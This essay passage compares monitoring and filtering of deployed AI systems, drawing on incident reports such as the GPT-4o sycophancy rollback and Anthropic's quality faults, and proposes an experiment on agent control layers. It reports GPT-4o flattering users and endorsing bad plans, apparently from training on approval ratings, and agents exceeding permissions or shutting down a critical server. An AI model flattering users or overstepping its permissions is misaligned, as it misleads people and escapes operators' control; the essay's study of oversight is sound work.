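OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual evaluations had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

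The company then monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The user trial probably had the same weakness as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's trials also relied partly on these ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in them. A filter would have struggled too, because praise for one user's plan may be deserved. A monitor could have detected the change by comparing how often the old and new versions endorsed the same bad plans, but only if someone had thought to measure this.

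Anthropic took longer to find three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers later that year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these dates:

| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal began | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests went to the wrong type of server |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Some answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious code errors |
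| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, reported that the company had addressed all the causes.

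The size of the routing error helps explain the delay. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. If 5% of answers are normally bad and the wrong servers double that rate, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 5.04%. A monitor would need to grade about 2.6 million answers for a 90% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 16%, it would need about 6,800. If it tracked each group of servers separately, about 250 answers from the faulty group would be enough.

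A similar case followed in 2026 with the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the agent's quality to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced the model's default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it instructed the model to write less. Anthropic reversed or fixed the changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

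Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The bug had also passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A broader set of evaluations later linked a 3% drop on one test to the instruction to write less. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by then.

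None of these accounts describes an automatic drift detector raising the first alarm. They are better evidence for monitoring live services, including user reports, than for any particular detector. They are a biased sample, because a company has little reason to publish a long report about a decline that its monitors caught within an hour. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

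### When a filter acts first

One of Anthropic's faults was visible in single answers. A filter could have flagged the first English answer with a stray Thai word, whereas the company took eight days to reverse the change that caused the fault. The filter would need to allow for translations and language lessons, but it wouldn't need to estimate an average across many answers. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

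Filters also have the advantage when a single action does the damage. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, give the example of an agent that shuts down a server holding a critical database because it misunderstands the server's role. Their proposed control layer receives each action as a request, with the agent's reasons, and checks it against the operator's rules and the true state of the system. In a test of their prototype, the rules blocked 93% of unsafe requests, and a consistency check rejected the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The design assumes that every change passes through the control layer, which is hard to ensure for the reasons given earlier in discussing filter coverage.

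A predictive monitor can't act this early on a new kind of task, because it first has to learn how runs usually develop. SafetyDrift's predictions stopped improving much after about 200 training runs. Wang and Wei used only 30 runs per scenario for ProbGuard, although they calculate that a formal guarantee on its estimates would take at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests. They collect these runs before deployment and don't update them, so the estimates could be outdated for a new version of the agent.

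### A direct comparison

Few experiments run a monitor and a filter on the same failures. Dhodapkar and Pishori come close, since every method in their test processed the same 72 runs, but they left out a filter that remembers the whole run. A fairer experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect 150 runs that fail through a single harmful action, 150 that fail through a sequence, and 3,000 harmless runs. None of the tasks appears in either system's training data.
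2. People who don't know either system's rules mark the first harmful action in each failed run and the last moment at which a response could have prevented the harm.
3. The researchers test a filter that receives only the proposed action, a filter that also receives the full history, a monitor, and a combination of the monitor and the second filter. They use separate runs to set each threshold so that every system interrupts about 1% of harmless runs.
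4. All the systems first run in shadow mode, so an early alarm doesn't prevent the failure it predicts. The researchers then restore each simulated run to the moment of the alarm and continue it twice, once with the response and once without. Pan and colleagues use paired runs like these to measure the effect of a single memory record.
5. The researchers count the failures each system prevents and the tasks the agent still completes. Blocking a harmful action before it takes effect counts as a success, however late the block comes.

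The samples in the first step are large enough to detect a useful difference. Suppose 12% of all failures are prevented only by the monitor and 2% only by the filter. About 145 failures would give a 90% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. The 3,000 harmless runs would measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The number of completed tasks matters because a system can look safe by preventing useful work. When Cao and colleagues had one model plan its steps in advance, the share of runs that exceeded their permissions fell from 61% to 8%. But among runs that stayed within their permissions, the success rate fell from 94% to 23%.

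A decline in performance needs a separate test because there is no single harmful action to mark as the failure. An operator could replay old requests through a copy of its service and introduce a known fault into 0.8% of them, then into 16%. The operator could then count how many bad answers would reach users before the monitor raises an alert and staff respond, and how many the filter would let through over the same period.

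If the filter with the full history prevents as many failures as the monitor, an earlier warning helps mainly when the last action can't be blocked or the earlier steps already do harm. For example, an agent that reads a manager's mailbox invades the manager's privacy even if it never sends anything.
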